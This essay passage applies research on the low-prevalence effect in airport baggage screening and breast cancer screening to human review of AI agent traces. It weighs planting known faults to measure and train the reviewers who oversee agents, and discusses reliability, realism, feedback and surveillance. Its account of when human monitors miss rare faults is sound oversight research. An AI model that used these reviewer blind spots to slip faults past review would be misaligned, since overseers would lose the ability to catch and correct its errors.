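In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, an overview of this and related work, reports that people missed tools significantly more often, and raised fewer false alarms, when 2% of the images contained a tool than when 50% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%.

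Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases were cancers. According to the overview, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than double the share they missed when cancers were common.

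The cases were the same, so radiologists could recognise many of the cancers missed in normal work. A company could use this design to tell Carla from Anna. It would plant faults sparingly in everyday traces, then later show the reviewer the traces whose faults they had missed, mixed with clean ones, and warn them that about half were faulty. Carla should then find the refund error, but Anna would still miss it.

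*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the idea that rarity mainly changes willingness to object. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

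The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Trace reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so they may shift less than the people in those experiments.

Most of the rare targets in the meta-analysis appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and serious faults in a good agent's traces may be rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The detection rate followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the rate by about the same amount.

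If the same holds for traces, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's faults as the agent improves. The company could still approve fewer faulty traces. If the share of faulty traces in the invented batch falls from 5% to 1% and the first reviewer's detection rate halves to 20%, the chance that an approved trace is faulty drops from 3.4% to 0.9%. But applying the effect to trace review is so far an extrapolation, because these experiments asked people to spot something in a picture, while finding the refund error requires thinking about what `total` means.

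### Bursts of frequent faults

Wolfe's group also tried seven remedies in 2007, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was placing a short burst of frequent targets with feedback among long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms.

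This is consistent with the finding that feedback makes the problem worse if, as Caruso and colleagues explain, people learn from feedback how common targets are. During a burst, they learn that targets are common, and they still expect this in the next stretch, when they get no feedback to correct them.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Others saw 50 extra displays containing a T, scattered through the session. Both groups got feedback only on the extra displays. Both found more of the ordinary Ts than in a session without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed very rare. The burst and the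 scattered displays worked about equally well.

But the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students had to look for either a T or an O. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people first looked at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often. As in the training experiments with missed alarms, people mainly got better at finding what they had already encountered. A company that plants only missing error checks may therefore not make its reviewers any more likely to notice a false assumption about refunds.

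Planting faults may also be no better than other uses of the same effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Planting faults to improve reviewers conflicts with planting them to measure reviewers. The scattered targets in the T experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. At that rate, planted faults change the behaviour they are supposed to measure, so the result will overstate how well reviewers do once the planting stops. Evans and colleagues avoided this by inserting cases slowly. A company that wants to do both could plant a few faults throughout the year and add occasional bursts of planted faults with feedback, leaving the bursts out of its figures.

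### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have used planted faults on a large scale for years. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If so, they examine the bag again without the added image.

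Trace review would need that second look too. People who have found one target often miss another. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small nodules, and only 4 reported a picture of a gorilla on the scan. A reviewer who catches a planted fault could overlook a real one in the same trace. The company also has to make sure that any planted fault the reviewer misses never reaches customers.

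Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many a screener must see before the score is reliable. Reliability here means the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance instead of luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has this reliability:

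*r*ₖ = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In the first half-year, 93 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Four times as many would give about 0.9. By the last half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 per screener, because most screeners now found nearly all the threats, so their scores hardly differed.

The scores also predicted how well screeners found real prohibited items, which matters more. The airport regularly sent people through with such items, and screeners found 79% of those hidden in baggage. If a screener scored one standard deviation above average on planted threats, their odds of finding a real item were almost 50% higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier comparison of this kind found a link in one set of data but not in another.

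### Objections to planting faults

Planted faults may differ from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated about a third of planted images as unrealistic. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a larger share of planted threats than of real items, so we shouldn't expect someone who finds 90% of the planted ones to find 90% of the real ones. But the link between scores on planted threats and detection of real items suggests that the scores can still show who is better or whether a team is declining, even if they are too high for everyone.

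A software company could make its planted faults more realistic by reusing mistakes its agents have made. For example, it could give the refund error and the agent's original reasoning to a team that hasn't seen them. But the company can reuse only mistakes that someone eventually found, and the ones nobody finds may be harder to catch.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults. Screeners sometimes spot a planted image because it looks artificial. At the European airport, detection of planted threats rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the library of about 1,000 images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. A company could also compare detection rates for new and old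 planted faults, since reviewers who have only memorised the old ones will catch fewer of the new ones.

Feedback may also teach screeners who only ever meet planted threats to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing there. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep sending people through with real items. Those tests also cover the rest of the checkpoint, such as hand searches. For code, the equivalent would be to put a faulty change through the whole process, including the automated tests and machine reviewers, and see whether anything stops it.

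The objection that testing can become surveillance is harder to answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Airports already use screeners' scores this way. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

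Mitchell and colleagues also mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people are judged by it. Reviewers who are paid for catching planted faults could earn more by objecting to more traces. A company that also measures false alarms would notice, but the airport in Buser's study could not measure them. Its system recorded only how many bags screeners had rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers had not taken out.

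A company can tell reviewers that it plants faults, as long as they don't know where the faults are. The screeners knew about the planted threats, and the radiologists in the breast-screening study had consented.

The scores also rest on too few planted faults to be used against individuals. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for a person. In the last half-year, a screener needed 324 planted threats to reach that level, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. A developer who meets two planted faults a week would need about three years to see that many. At that pace, a company can use the results to decide whether its team needs more time, practice or help, but it can't reliably rank its reviewers.
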